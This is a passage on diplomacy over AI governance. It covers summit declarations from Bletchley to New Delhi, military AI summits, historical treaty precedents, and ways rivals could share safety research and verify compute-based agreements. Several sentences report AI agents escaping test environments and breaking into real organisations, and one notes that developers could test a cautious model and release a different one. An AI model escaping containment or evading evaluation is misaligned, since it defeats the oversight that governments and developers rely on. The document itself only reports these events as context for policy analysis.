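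Pairing gives each side a clause it wants in return for one it dislikes. REAIM (2023), the call to action from the first military AI summit, says in one sentence that adopting AI too slowly may put an army at a disadvantage and that adopting it too early may cause harm. The REAIM text of 2024 calls for human control over actions critical to "sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The word "sovereign" reassures the nuclear powers, and the closing phrase reassures the states that want them to disarm. However, each side may later carry out the half it likes and neglect the other.

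Rivals can sometimes agree on a word because each side can read it differently. The signatories in New Delhi promised to respect "national sovereignty". For the Trump administration, AI sovereignty means national systems that partner countries build with American technology. According to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without having to take sides. Both governments could sign the same sentence while competing for the same customer countries. Some disputes have no such word. Delegates at the autonomous weapons talks could not agree on "negotiate", and Beijing avoided the American term "super intelligence" when it named the two countries' new dialogue.

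Statements of AI principles often use the same words to mean different things. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 sets of principles from companies, governments and other bodies. Transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of them, but the documents differed on what these words meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Most of the documents came from wealthy countries, so rivalry between great powers can't be the main reason for these differences. A drafter who relies on a vague word postpones the argument until somebody has to apply the text, and by then each government can claim that the text supports its view.

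The last tool is to replace some or all of the negotiated text with a chair's summary, which the chair issues on its own authority without needing participants' approval. At Bletchley, the UK government published the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) alongside the agreed declaration. The government also used a chair's statement for the safety-testing agreement, which China did not back. A chair can report a disagreement or a majority view without asking anybody to sign it, so a reluctant government doesn't have to refuse publicly. But no government has to defend the result, and a rival can dismiss it as the host's opinion.

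### What governments signed between 2023 and 2026

The three summit declarations and two General Assembly resolutions below are all non-binding.

| Text | Who accepted it | Rights | National discretion | Safety | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain and China | Protection of human rights "needs to be addressed" | Policies may differ with "national circumstances" | Warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Support for developing countries' AI capacity |
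| US-led resolution, March 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote; 123 co-sponsors, including China | Call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Rules in line with "national priorities and circumstances" | Testing before and after release | Aid, and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" |
| China-led resolution, July 2024 | General Assembly, without a vote; more than 140 sponsors, and American support | Human rights "must be respected" | Aid that follows countries' own needs and policies | General call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems | The main subject |
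| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the United States or Britain | AI should be "human rights based" | Countries should have "ownership of their transition strategies" | Praise for earlier summits and their voluntary commitments | A leading priority, with open models and sustainability |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN farm-finance agency, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran | No mention | "respecting national sovereignty" | No mention of safety, risk or harm; a section on "secure and trusted AI" | The main subject |

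Signatory counts vary because governments can join late. New Zealand joined the Bletchley declaration almost a year after the summit, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Paris figure comes from the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), while Climate Action, a sustainability events organiser, counted 61 countries. Two days after the New Delhi summit, Deccan Chronicle's *88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91.

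The two resolutions of 2024 involved the most visible bargaining. VOA (2024) reported that American officials spent more than three months on theirs and consulted about 120 countries, and PBS named Russia, China and Cuba among them. China was not among the 55 sponsors listed on the draft of 11 March, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), but it had become one by the time the Assembly adopted the resolution ten days later. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reports that China held four rounds of consultations on its own resolution. Each resolution contains material that the other side wanted. The American one has long passages on aid to poorer countries, and the Chinese one refers to human rights several times.

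China gave up more in its UN resolution on AI than its ambassador's remarks suggested. Fu Cong told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The General Assembly resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), supports a central role for the UN only in "international development cooperation". It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day of the vote, Fu said that a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI did not fit that description. The United States had accepted the phrase but went ahead with the rule, which took effect the following January.

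Two allies, Britain and the United States, rejected the Paris statement for different reasons. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Vance, speaking for the United States, warned against excessive regulation. The statement also favoured environmentally sustainable AI, gender equality and the planned UN dialogue, causes the new American administration did not want to promote. Adding security duties to satisfy Britain might have made the text even less acceptable to the United States.

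### Whether more signatures meant thinner commitments

Across the three summit declarations, the number of countries rose from 28 to 58 to 87 while the safety commitments became weaker. In the Bletchley declaration, governments "resolve" to do something four times, including to support a research network on the most advanced models. In the New Delhi declaration, "voluntary" appears ten times and the signatories "take note" of something six times. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a document means neither approving nor rejecting it.

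The New Delhi text also shows that supporters of stronger language will give it up to keep a forum together. Of the 58 countries on the published Paris list, 51 also appear on the New Delhi list. In 2025 those 51 had asked for AI based on human rights, and a year later they endorsed a declaration that didn't mention rights. Perhaps they thought that American participation was worth the omission, or that a non-binding text wasn't worth a quarrel with India.

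But the General Assembly's resolutions don't fit the pattern. All 193 members let the American resolution pass, and its clause on rights is firmer than anything in the three declarations. However, letting a resolution pass takes less political commitment than signing a declaration. The clause also covers only AI systems that are "impossible to operate" in line with human rights law, and a government that runs a surveillance system can nearly always argue that the system can be operated lawfully.

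Which state was reluctant seems to have mattered more than how many states signed. China accepted all five texts, four of which refer to human rights. The United States accepted such language under President Biden but refused to sign the Paris statement under President Trump. It then signed the New Delhi text, which no longer mentioned rights or safety. The largest concession since 2024 may therefore have been made to the United States, a democracy, although India's interest in development would probably have shaped the text anyway. Five texts from different hosts aren't enough to show which cause mattered more.

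### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in 2023. In contrast, these summits have produced more specific texts with fewer signatories.

| Summit and text | Governments present | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023: Call to Action | No agreed count | 57, or more than 60 | Yes | Yes |
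| Seoul, September 2024: Blueprint for Action | 96 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026: Pathways to Action | 85 | 35 at the close, 45 by July | No | No |

Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states that backed the Hague text, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* put the number above 60. The text was easy to sign because it asks governments to exchange experience and write national strategies, and does not mention nuclear weapons. Even so, China and the United States preferred to pursue further work elsewhere. China recommended the UN, while the United States put forward its own declaration on military AI. The South China Morning Post reported that 45 countries, not including China, had joined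 the declaration by that November.

The Seoul text went further. RSIS (2025), a Singapore research institute, singled out its parts on human control over nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data handling. About 30 of the governments present, including China's, did not endorse the text, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, the German broadcaster DW reported. China probably did not object to the nuclear principle itself, because two months later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have been less willing to accept the principle in a forum that two American allies had founded.

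Only 35 of the 85 governments had signed the declaration when the A Coruña summit closed on 5 February 2026, according to Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The number rose to 40 three weeks later, and by July the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45, including Pakistan and Ghana. Slow approval at home explains part of the low initial figure, but the total was still well below Seoul's 61.

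One explanation is that the text had become more concrete. It contains 20 principles, including clear chains of command and the sharing of information about national oversight. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies. The drafters had made the text easier to endorse by asking states to share information only "where consistent with national security". They had also left out three of the five main recommendations of the summits' own expert commission, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The three were a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts.

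The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma". Governments would all be safer if everyone used military AI with restraint, but each fears being the only one to hold back. That fear also existed in 2023 and 2024, when more governments signed, so it explains the later fall in signatories only if the race had intensified or the restraints had become tighter.

Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which was unrelated to differences between democracies and autocracies. Some governments hesitated to sign joint agreements because they were unsure of the alliance's future, and RSIS mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland. But by July, 22 of the EU's 27 members had signed. Even if the other five had all signed in Seoul, they and the United States would account for only six of the net loss of 16 signatories,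 so the dispute can't explain most of the fall unless it also worried governments outside Europe.

The five EU members that did not sign are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, so they may have wanted to avoid offending Washington or to keep their armies free of limits that Russia does not accept. Finland signed, although it also borders Russia.

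The UN may have drawn some interest away from the summits. RSIS calls this explanation misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI and meant the two efforts to support each other. Whatever the sponsors intended, another government could still decide that it need not sign a summit text when it can discuss the subject at the UN. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), said in A Coruña that the summits had reached an "inflection point" as UN work on military AI was growing. The A Coruña summit also took place months later than planned, and RSIS thinks the summits lost some momentum in the delay. As of late February, nobody had announced a fourth summit.

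### A dialogue without a treaty to negotiate

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, prioritised discussion over negotiating a commitment. Companies, academics and campaigners took part alongside governments. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the main result was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI governance efforts without creating a world regulator. A UN partnerships hub would help groups of states, companies and researchers work together on subjects such as labelling AI-generated material.

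Costa Rica suggested a more specific aim, a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House describes this as shared terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages. A developer could then show that a system meets several countries' rules without repeating every certification. Chatham House considers these measures technical enough to continue despite political tension. That is plausible for the layout of an incident report, but categories of risk will be harder to agree on, because a government that sorts systems by their danger to individual rights will rank some differently from one that sorts them by danger to public order.

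Neither China nor the United States had to sign anything at the Dialogue, so it did not have to reconcile their views of the UN's role. As Chatham House points out, it can't bind either country and is likely to be more useful to countries outside their rivalry. It took long negotiations to create, and its first session produced a proposal for more coordination. Any benefit from those negotiations therefore depends on what the hub and the smaller groups do next.

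### Trading between subjects at Helsinki

The best-known bargain between rival blocs was the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975. The signatories included the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every European country. The negotiators sorted the issues into three "baskets". The first covered security and borders, the second trade, science and the environment, and the third human contacts, such as family reunification, travel and access to information.

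The Soviet Union wanted Western countries to accept the borders that had existed in Europe since the Second World War, and its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted a grand summit to mark this. Western governments made progress on the third basket a condition for that summit. Every decision needed consensus, so neither side could take only its preferred basket. The text also paired competing demands within its ten guiding principles, which included respect for human rights but also non-intervention in internal affairs and each state's right to determine its own laws. West Germany obtained a clause allowing borders to change peacefully and by agreement.

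People have disagreed about whether the human-rights passages mattered. At the time, American critics accused President Gerald Ford of accepting the Soviet Union's borders in return for paper promises. Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the promises had helped bring down communist rule. Soviet dissidents founded a group in Moscow in 1976 to monitor their government's compliance, and Czechoslovak dissidents cited the act in Charter 77, their 1977 protest. Follow-up meetings in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna gave Western governments a regular chance to raise individual cases.

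At first the sceptics seemed right. Soviet police arrested the Moscow group's founder, Yuri Orlov, within a year, and by 1982 so many of its members were in prison or exile that the group disbanded. Economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to use force probably did more than the text to end communist rule in Eastern Europe. Still, activists had a document that their own government had signed and the Soviet press had printed in full. The text seems to have mattered because people were willing to use it despite the risk of prison or exile, and because the signatories had agreed to meet again and review it.

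AI summits are held regularly but include hardly any review of earlier commitments. The Paris statement at least noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, but the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention any earlier summit. A host could add a Helsinki-style review with little effort by putting the previous year's promises on the next agenda.

Copying the bargain itself would be harder. Western governments could give Brezhnev what he wanted because West Germany had already accepted the existing borders in practice, in treaties of the early 1970s. On AI, China most wants the United States to end its controls on chips and investment, which American officials regard as protecting their country's lead. A more realistic trade would involve things that matter less to one side than to the other. For example, rich countries could offer poorer ones training and computing time in exchange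 for a common system of incident reports. China might join such a deal because it has made capacity-building a central part of its own programme.

### Agreement and failure on cyber norms

UN talks on cyberattacks show what happens when negotiators try to make a general phrase precise. The General Assembly has repeatedly asked small groups of government experts to consider how states should behave in cyberspace. In 2015 a group from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under one of them, states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The experts also confirmed that international law applies to cyberspace, but said little about how.

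The next group, with experts from 25 countries, tried to settle that question and failed in 2017. The United States wanted the report to state that the law of armed conflict, the right of self-defence and the right to take countermeasures apply to cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war, and Russia and China reportedly had similar objections. The American expert replied that some governments seemed to want no limits on their own actions. Because the group worked by consensus, the dispute blocked the whole report, including the parts that nobody opposed.

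In 2018 the Assembly responded to the split by creating two groups, one sponsored by Russia and open to every state, and another sponsored by the United States and made up of 25 experts. Small delegations had to follow both, but the arrangement kept the two powers talking to each other, and both groups reached consensus in 2021. The experts accepted that the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations, but only during armed conflict, and added that recalling its principles does not encourage war. They left further details for later study. The open group kept contested proposals out of its agreed report, and its chair published them in a separate summary.

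Six years of work after 2015 had produced explanations of the eleven norms but no new ones. Agreement on the text had not guaranteed compliance. In December 2015, five months after the experts finished their report, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denied carrying out. Other governments could cite the norms as an agreed standard when they condemned such attacks, but could not use them to stop the attacks.

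The experience of 2017 suggests that a whole AI text should not depend on its hardest paragraph. Negotiators can put definitions of terms such as "human control" or "unacceptable risk" in a separate annex, or leave the competing versions to a chair's summary. Governments could then adopt a format for incident reports even if they fail to agree on what human control means.

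## Sharing technical information and checking promises between rivals

Governments that have agreed on a text still have to decide how much to tell one another about the AI systems it covers. A government can't judge whether a foreign model is dangerous without knowing how it was tested, or learn from an accident without knowing what went wrong. But the same details can help a competitor or an attacker. A full account of how OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026 helps other laboratories close the same gaps, but also helps anyone who wants to repeat the attack on Hugging Face.

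Checking promises raises the same difficulty. Suppose two rivals agree that neither will train a model above a certain size without first testing it for dangerous abilities. To check this, each needs to know where the other keeps its chips, what the chips ran and what the tests found, which comes close to a full description of the other's AI programme. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem is the main obstacle to arms agreements, because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers the state's security. If no level of monitoring does both, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even when both would prefer one.

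### What each kind of cooperation reveals

Agreeing on vocabulary reveals the least, since two governments can settle what counts as an "AI incident" without describing a single one. Joint work on published science reveals little more, because both sides could already read the papers. Such work is common, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

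Shared test methods reveal more, because a technique for measuring a model can also improve it. Evaluators try to draw out a model's best performance to find the limits of what it can do. One early technique was to tell a language model to "think step by step", which improved results so much that some developers built the instruction into their products.

Joint testing may also give a foreign partner access to the model itself or to the systems that run it. Inspection exposes the most, because visitors to a data centre can see its hardware and security arrangements even if they came only to count chips.

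The risk of sharing technical information depends as much on the subject as on the activity. Questions that test whether a model invents facts are harmless to share, but readers could learn from questions about making a pathogen which steps experts consider difficult. The risk of sharing incident reports also depends on what they contain. The notification system that the United States and China have discussed could work with a short message saying that an accident has happened and who is dealing with it, without the technical cause.

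### Which safety research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of technical work against four risks. Cooperation might make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in harmful ways. It might help a rival catch up. It might expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It might also let a partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

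| Area | Raises AI abilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Research on verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

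Protocols are agreed procedures for situations such as reporting an incident or responding when a model crosses a danger threshold. They score best because their drafters write down what all sides already know, and nobody needs access to a model. Verification research, which looks for ways to confirm claims about AI systems, scores nearly as well because a method that confirms how much computing a training run used doesn't improve the model. The remaining risk comes mostly from hardware. Engineers who design a monitor for a chip may have to disclose how the chip works, and a partner could hide a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

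Shared infrastructure includes computing clusters, which someone could use to build a dangerous system as easily as to study one. Software for running tests is much safer to share, and Britain and Singapore have each developed a package that other countries' institutes use. The risk of sharing evaluations varies most, because some, such as tests of hacking ability or weapons knowledge, require expertise that governments guard.

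These ratings cover only risks, because the paper doesn't compare the benefits of the four areas. Protocols may look safe partly because they require little of anyone, but they also carry a political risk, because states and companies have used standards bodies to favour their own technology. Research on verification is also safer than verification itself, since two rivals can design an inspection method together and still refuse to let each other's inspectors in.

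The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and none of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation. A Chinese team might rate verification as riskier, because China has less computing power and more reason to hide how much it has. The paper dates from April 2025, and AI agents have since broken into real organisations, so methods for testing hacking ability have probably become more sensitive.

### Giving a rival a safety device

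A state can sometimes make itself safer by giving a rival a safety technique and asking for nothing back. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for all US nuclear weapons placed with NATO commands. These "permissive action links" stop anyone without proper authority from detonating a weapon. Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have threatened Americans too, and the first locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

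The technology for locking nuclear weapons became harder to share as it improved. Engineers built later locks deep into the weapon, so explaining how a lock worked meant revealing part of the weapon's design. When China asked about the technology in the 1990s, the Clinton administration reportedly refused for that reason.

Bucknall and colleagues think a state might similarly share a technique that reliably stops an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval. The comparison with locks on bombs fails in two ways. First, many AI safety techniques make a model more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both less likely to cause harm and easier to sell. Second, engineers could show that a lock worked, but nobody has yet shown that any technique will control the most capable AI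 systems.

Standards for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are closer to the early locks. Two countries can agree on how a laboratory should store weights without showing each other the weights or the actual defences. Each would gain if the other's models were harder for criminals to steal. But each government's spies may want the other's models to stay poorly protected.

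### A shared scientific report

The International AI Safety Report is the best working example of rivals sharing published science. The countries that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for it, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. Britain commissioned the 2026 edition, and staff at its AI Security Institute act as the secretariat, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute.

For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, but the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content. Neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. In its July 2025 notice, *International AI Safety Report*, the UK government said it expects panel members to promote the findings in their own countries.

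Governments on the UN's climate panel, by contrast, approve the summary of each major report line by line, which gives them a stake in the result but lets a reluctant state haggle over every sentence. Bengio's team doesn't need wording that every government accepts, so it can describe disagreements instead of hiding them. The January 2025 edition, for instance, reported that some experts thought it implausible that AI would escape human control within several years, while others thought it likely. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the findings.

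China has a member on the 2026 panel, but the United States is missing from IISD's list of countries. The American government backed the first edition but declined to back the second, according to *Disappointed But Not Surprised* in the newsletter equitablefutures, which cites Bengio. The country with most of the world's AI computing power therefore has no official adviser on the panel, though American researchers still helped with the report. The method seems to have handled the rivalry between the United States and China better than it handled the change of government in the United States. Because the report relies mainly on published evidence, governments can't learn from it what companies and intelligence agencies keep to themselves.

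### Joint tests by the safety institutes

Members of the network of government testing institutes, which includes the United States but not China, have also tested models together. They ran the first exercise in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

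Britain, Singapore and Japan led the third exercise, published in July 2025, which tested agents that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

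The main aim was to improve the methods rather than to rank the models. Two laboratories can give the same model different scores if one phrases the task differently, allows more attempts or translates the task badly. Unless institutes find and remove such differences, one country has little reason to trust another's results. The network has since issued a best-practice document, which UK AISI has made available.

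These exercises took place among friendly governments, yet UK AISI's list of participants in the third does not include the United States. The members started with a fairly harmless subject before moving to more sensitive ones, and a joint exercise with China would probably have to start with a harmless subject too. Language is a good candidate because testers need people who know each language and culture well, and a finding that a model breaks its safety rules more often in Mandarin would be useful to both sides.

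Rivals can also test some of each other's models without asking. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and in September 2025 the American institute published its own tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private, so Chinese testers usually have only the access a customer has. But this testing happens after release, and it doesn't show a foreign government what the developer found beforehand.

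### Finding the right Chinese counterpart

A government that wants to test models together with China first has to work out whom to ask. The obvious candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its founders launched it alongside the Paris summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's equivalent of the British and American institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and Chinese-language documents, found that it is quite different from those institutes.

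The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its main job is to represent China in talks abroad and advise the government. As of June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its English-only website listed Tsinghua's address and telephone number. The British institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Several of the Chinese association's members do test models, so a foreign institute may need the association for an introduction and one of those members for the technical work.

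It was hard to tell which body would get the role. During 2024, rival groups set up institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister who announced the association, says it has government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry backs it. They suspect that the state's main motive was to gain a place in global discussions. They also think several of the scientists involved are sincerely worried about catastrophic accidents.

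Because of this uncertainty, a foreign partner has to spend time and legal fees finding out which member holds the expertise, whether that member can speak for the government and what links it has to the armed forces. One member, a research centre under the industry ministry, also works for the military industry. The United States has put the Beijing Academy on a trade blacklist, which makes contact harder for American bodies. Singapore has nevertheless worked with the academy on testing models for weaknesses, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations.

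Chinese officials face a similar problem with the United States. After spending a year building trust with one set of American officials, they may have to start again with another. The founding director of the US AI Safety Institute resigned soon after President Trump took office in January 2025. That June, the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept many of its functions.

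Singer and colleagues suggest that each country adopt similar safety practices for its own reasons, which wouldn't require either to reveal anything to the other. For example, only three Chinese companies joined the international commitments made at the Seoul summit, one at the time and two later, but seventeen, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a Chinese version. The drawback is that neither country can tell whether the other's companies keep their word.

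### Methods for checking an AI agreement

Proposals for checking AI agreements focus mostly on chips, because the most capable models need very large numbers of them and chips are easier to count than software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the problem into separate questions: where the computing power is, whether a known data centre is running a large training job, and whether safety test results are authentic. The last question matters because a developer could test a cautious version of a model and release another.

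*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups possible verification methods into six layers. Some are built into the chips, some are attached to the equipment around them, and some depend on people. The table covers several of these methods and two others that don't need an agreement.

| Method | How it works | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | Satellite images, electricity use and sales records reveal large data centres | In use, but cannot show what the chips are computing |
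| Labels on AI-made content | Software adds a watermark or a signed record of origin | In use, but people can often remove the label |
| Certificates from chips | A chip signs a record of the program it ran | Some chips can confirm their software; a version that rivals would trust is a proposal |
| Network taps | A device records traffic between chips, which differs between training a model and serving customers | Proposal |
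| Partial re-execution | A checker repeats random pieces of a job and compares the results | Proposal for use between states |
| Sensors | Instruments measure power use or similar signals to estimate how much computing took place | Proposal for use between states |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations and receive protection | Common in other fields; no AI treaty uses one |

Partial re-execution is promising because a checker can test a developer's record of a training run by repeating only a small share of the work. The developer records the run in many short segments, and the checker repeats 60 of them, chosen at random. If 5% of the segments are false, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only 1% are false, the chance drops to about 45%, and the checker has to repeat about 300 segments to get back to 95%. In a run with a million segments, that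 is 0.03% of the total.

The method is harder to use in practice than the arithmetic suggests. To repeat a segment, the checker needs the model and its training data, so the work would have to happen in a secure room that neither side controls alone. Chips don't always produce exactly the same numbers twice, so checkers must allow a margin of error, which a cheat could try to exploit. The method also covers only the chips that a developer declares, so hidden data centres must be found first. Chip tracking would have to begin early, because it's hard to work out years after a sale where the chips went.

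In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues described methods for checking computing use as being at an early stage. They were even more doubtful about formal proofs that a system meets its specification. Such proofs can't yet handle language models or complex agents that interact with people. Rules based on chips have another weakness, because a computing limit that now catches every dangerous model may miss some as developers learn to do more with less computing.

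### Seismologists before the test ban

Rivals have developed ways to check a treaty before agreeing on one. In 1976, after a Swedish proposal, the disarmament committee in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, made up mostly of seismologists. American and Soviet officials disagreed about whether underground nuclear tests could be detected, and the group's task was to design a system for exchanging earthquake data that might settle the question. More than 50 countries took part in the group, which met once or twice a year until 1996 and worked by consensus.

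The experts started with data that revealed little. In their first worldwide trial, in 1984, they mainly exchanged summary measurements that each country's seismologists had read off their own recordings, as Console recounts in *The GSE Story*. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging the recordings themselves, which would let others check the measurements. The group planned its third trial as a realistic rehearsal of a global monitoring system, according to *GSETT 3* (1994). When governments finished negotiating the test-ban treaty in 1996, the seismic part of its monitoring system was already running as an experiment, and they modelled three other networks on it.

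The group had long mandates and could choose its own leaders, and national institutes paid for most of the work. American and Soviet scientists also measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms-control agreements.

An AI version could begin just as modestly, with scientists from both countries testing re-execution or network taps on an old model that anyone can download, so that neither side risked a secret. But other countries can detect a nuclear explosion with their own seismometers, without the tester's help, whereas a training run sends out no such signal. Seismologists also had twenty years to perfect their methods for a weapon that changed slowly, and they wanted the data for studying earthquakes anyway. AI developers change their methods every few months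 and have no comparable reason to let outsiders record what their chips do.

Checking promises is expensive even when it works. The CTBTO, the Vienna body that runs the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban treaty, had a budget of $139 million in 2025, although the treaty has still not taken effect. Its total resources since 1997 come to about $3.1 billion, about 80% of it for verification (CTBTO, 2025).

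### Inspections that let a site keep its secrets

Chemical-weapons inspectors face the information dilemma because a factory that complies with the treaty may still have much to hide from competitors. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that any member state can ask for a surprise "challenge" inspection of a suspected site in another. Only specially designated inspectors may carry one out under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The treaty balances verification with confidentiality through "managed access".

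During an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the site's managers can cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off computers. They can limit the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals are present, so inspectors don't learn what else the factory makes. They can ask inspectors to choose some rooms at random instead of seeing every room. In return, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it conceals has nothing to do with chemical weapons. Inspectors must consider the state's proposals for protecting sensitive items at any stage of the visit. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, a state also gets at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee is cleared to see confidential information about activities on its territory.

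The narrow question is the most useful part for AI. An inspector could ask whether a data centre ran any training job above an agreed size and get only a "yes" or "no", as a chemist learns only whether a banned substance is present. But nobody has a list of dangerous models equivalent to the chemists' list of substances. Managed access also lets a site switch off its computers, which inspectors would need to examine in a data centre.

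In a challenge inspection under the chemical-weapons treaty, the inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Nerve agents leave traces that are hard to remove in that time, but a company could copy a model elsewhere and delete the original in an afternoon. Inspectors of AI would therefore depend on tamper-proof records that the machines had been making continuously before the inspection. Governments may also hesitate to use even a well-designed right of inspection. No state asked for a challenge inspection in the first 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1997.

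## Managing companies, scientists, campaigners and critics at home

Companies own most of the AI models and data centres that an inspector would need to examine. In nuclear weapons negotiations, governments could ask scientists in their own laboratories for advice, but a diplomat who wants to know what an AI model can do, or how an agent escaped from its test environment, usually has to ask the developer. A forum without companies therefore lacks much of the relevant knowledge, but admitting them gives a platform to firms that governments may want to restrain.

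UN talks on cybersecurity ran into this difficulty first, because private firms make almost all of the technology. According to SC Media's *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group on cybersecurity*, Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has argued that companies shouldn't have the same standing as countries because they don't represent citizens. But he also argued that no agreement will work without their support.

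### A voice, but on whose terms?

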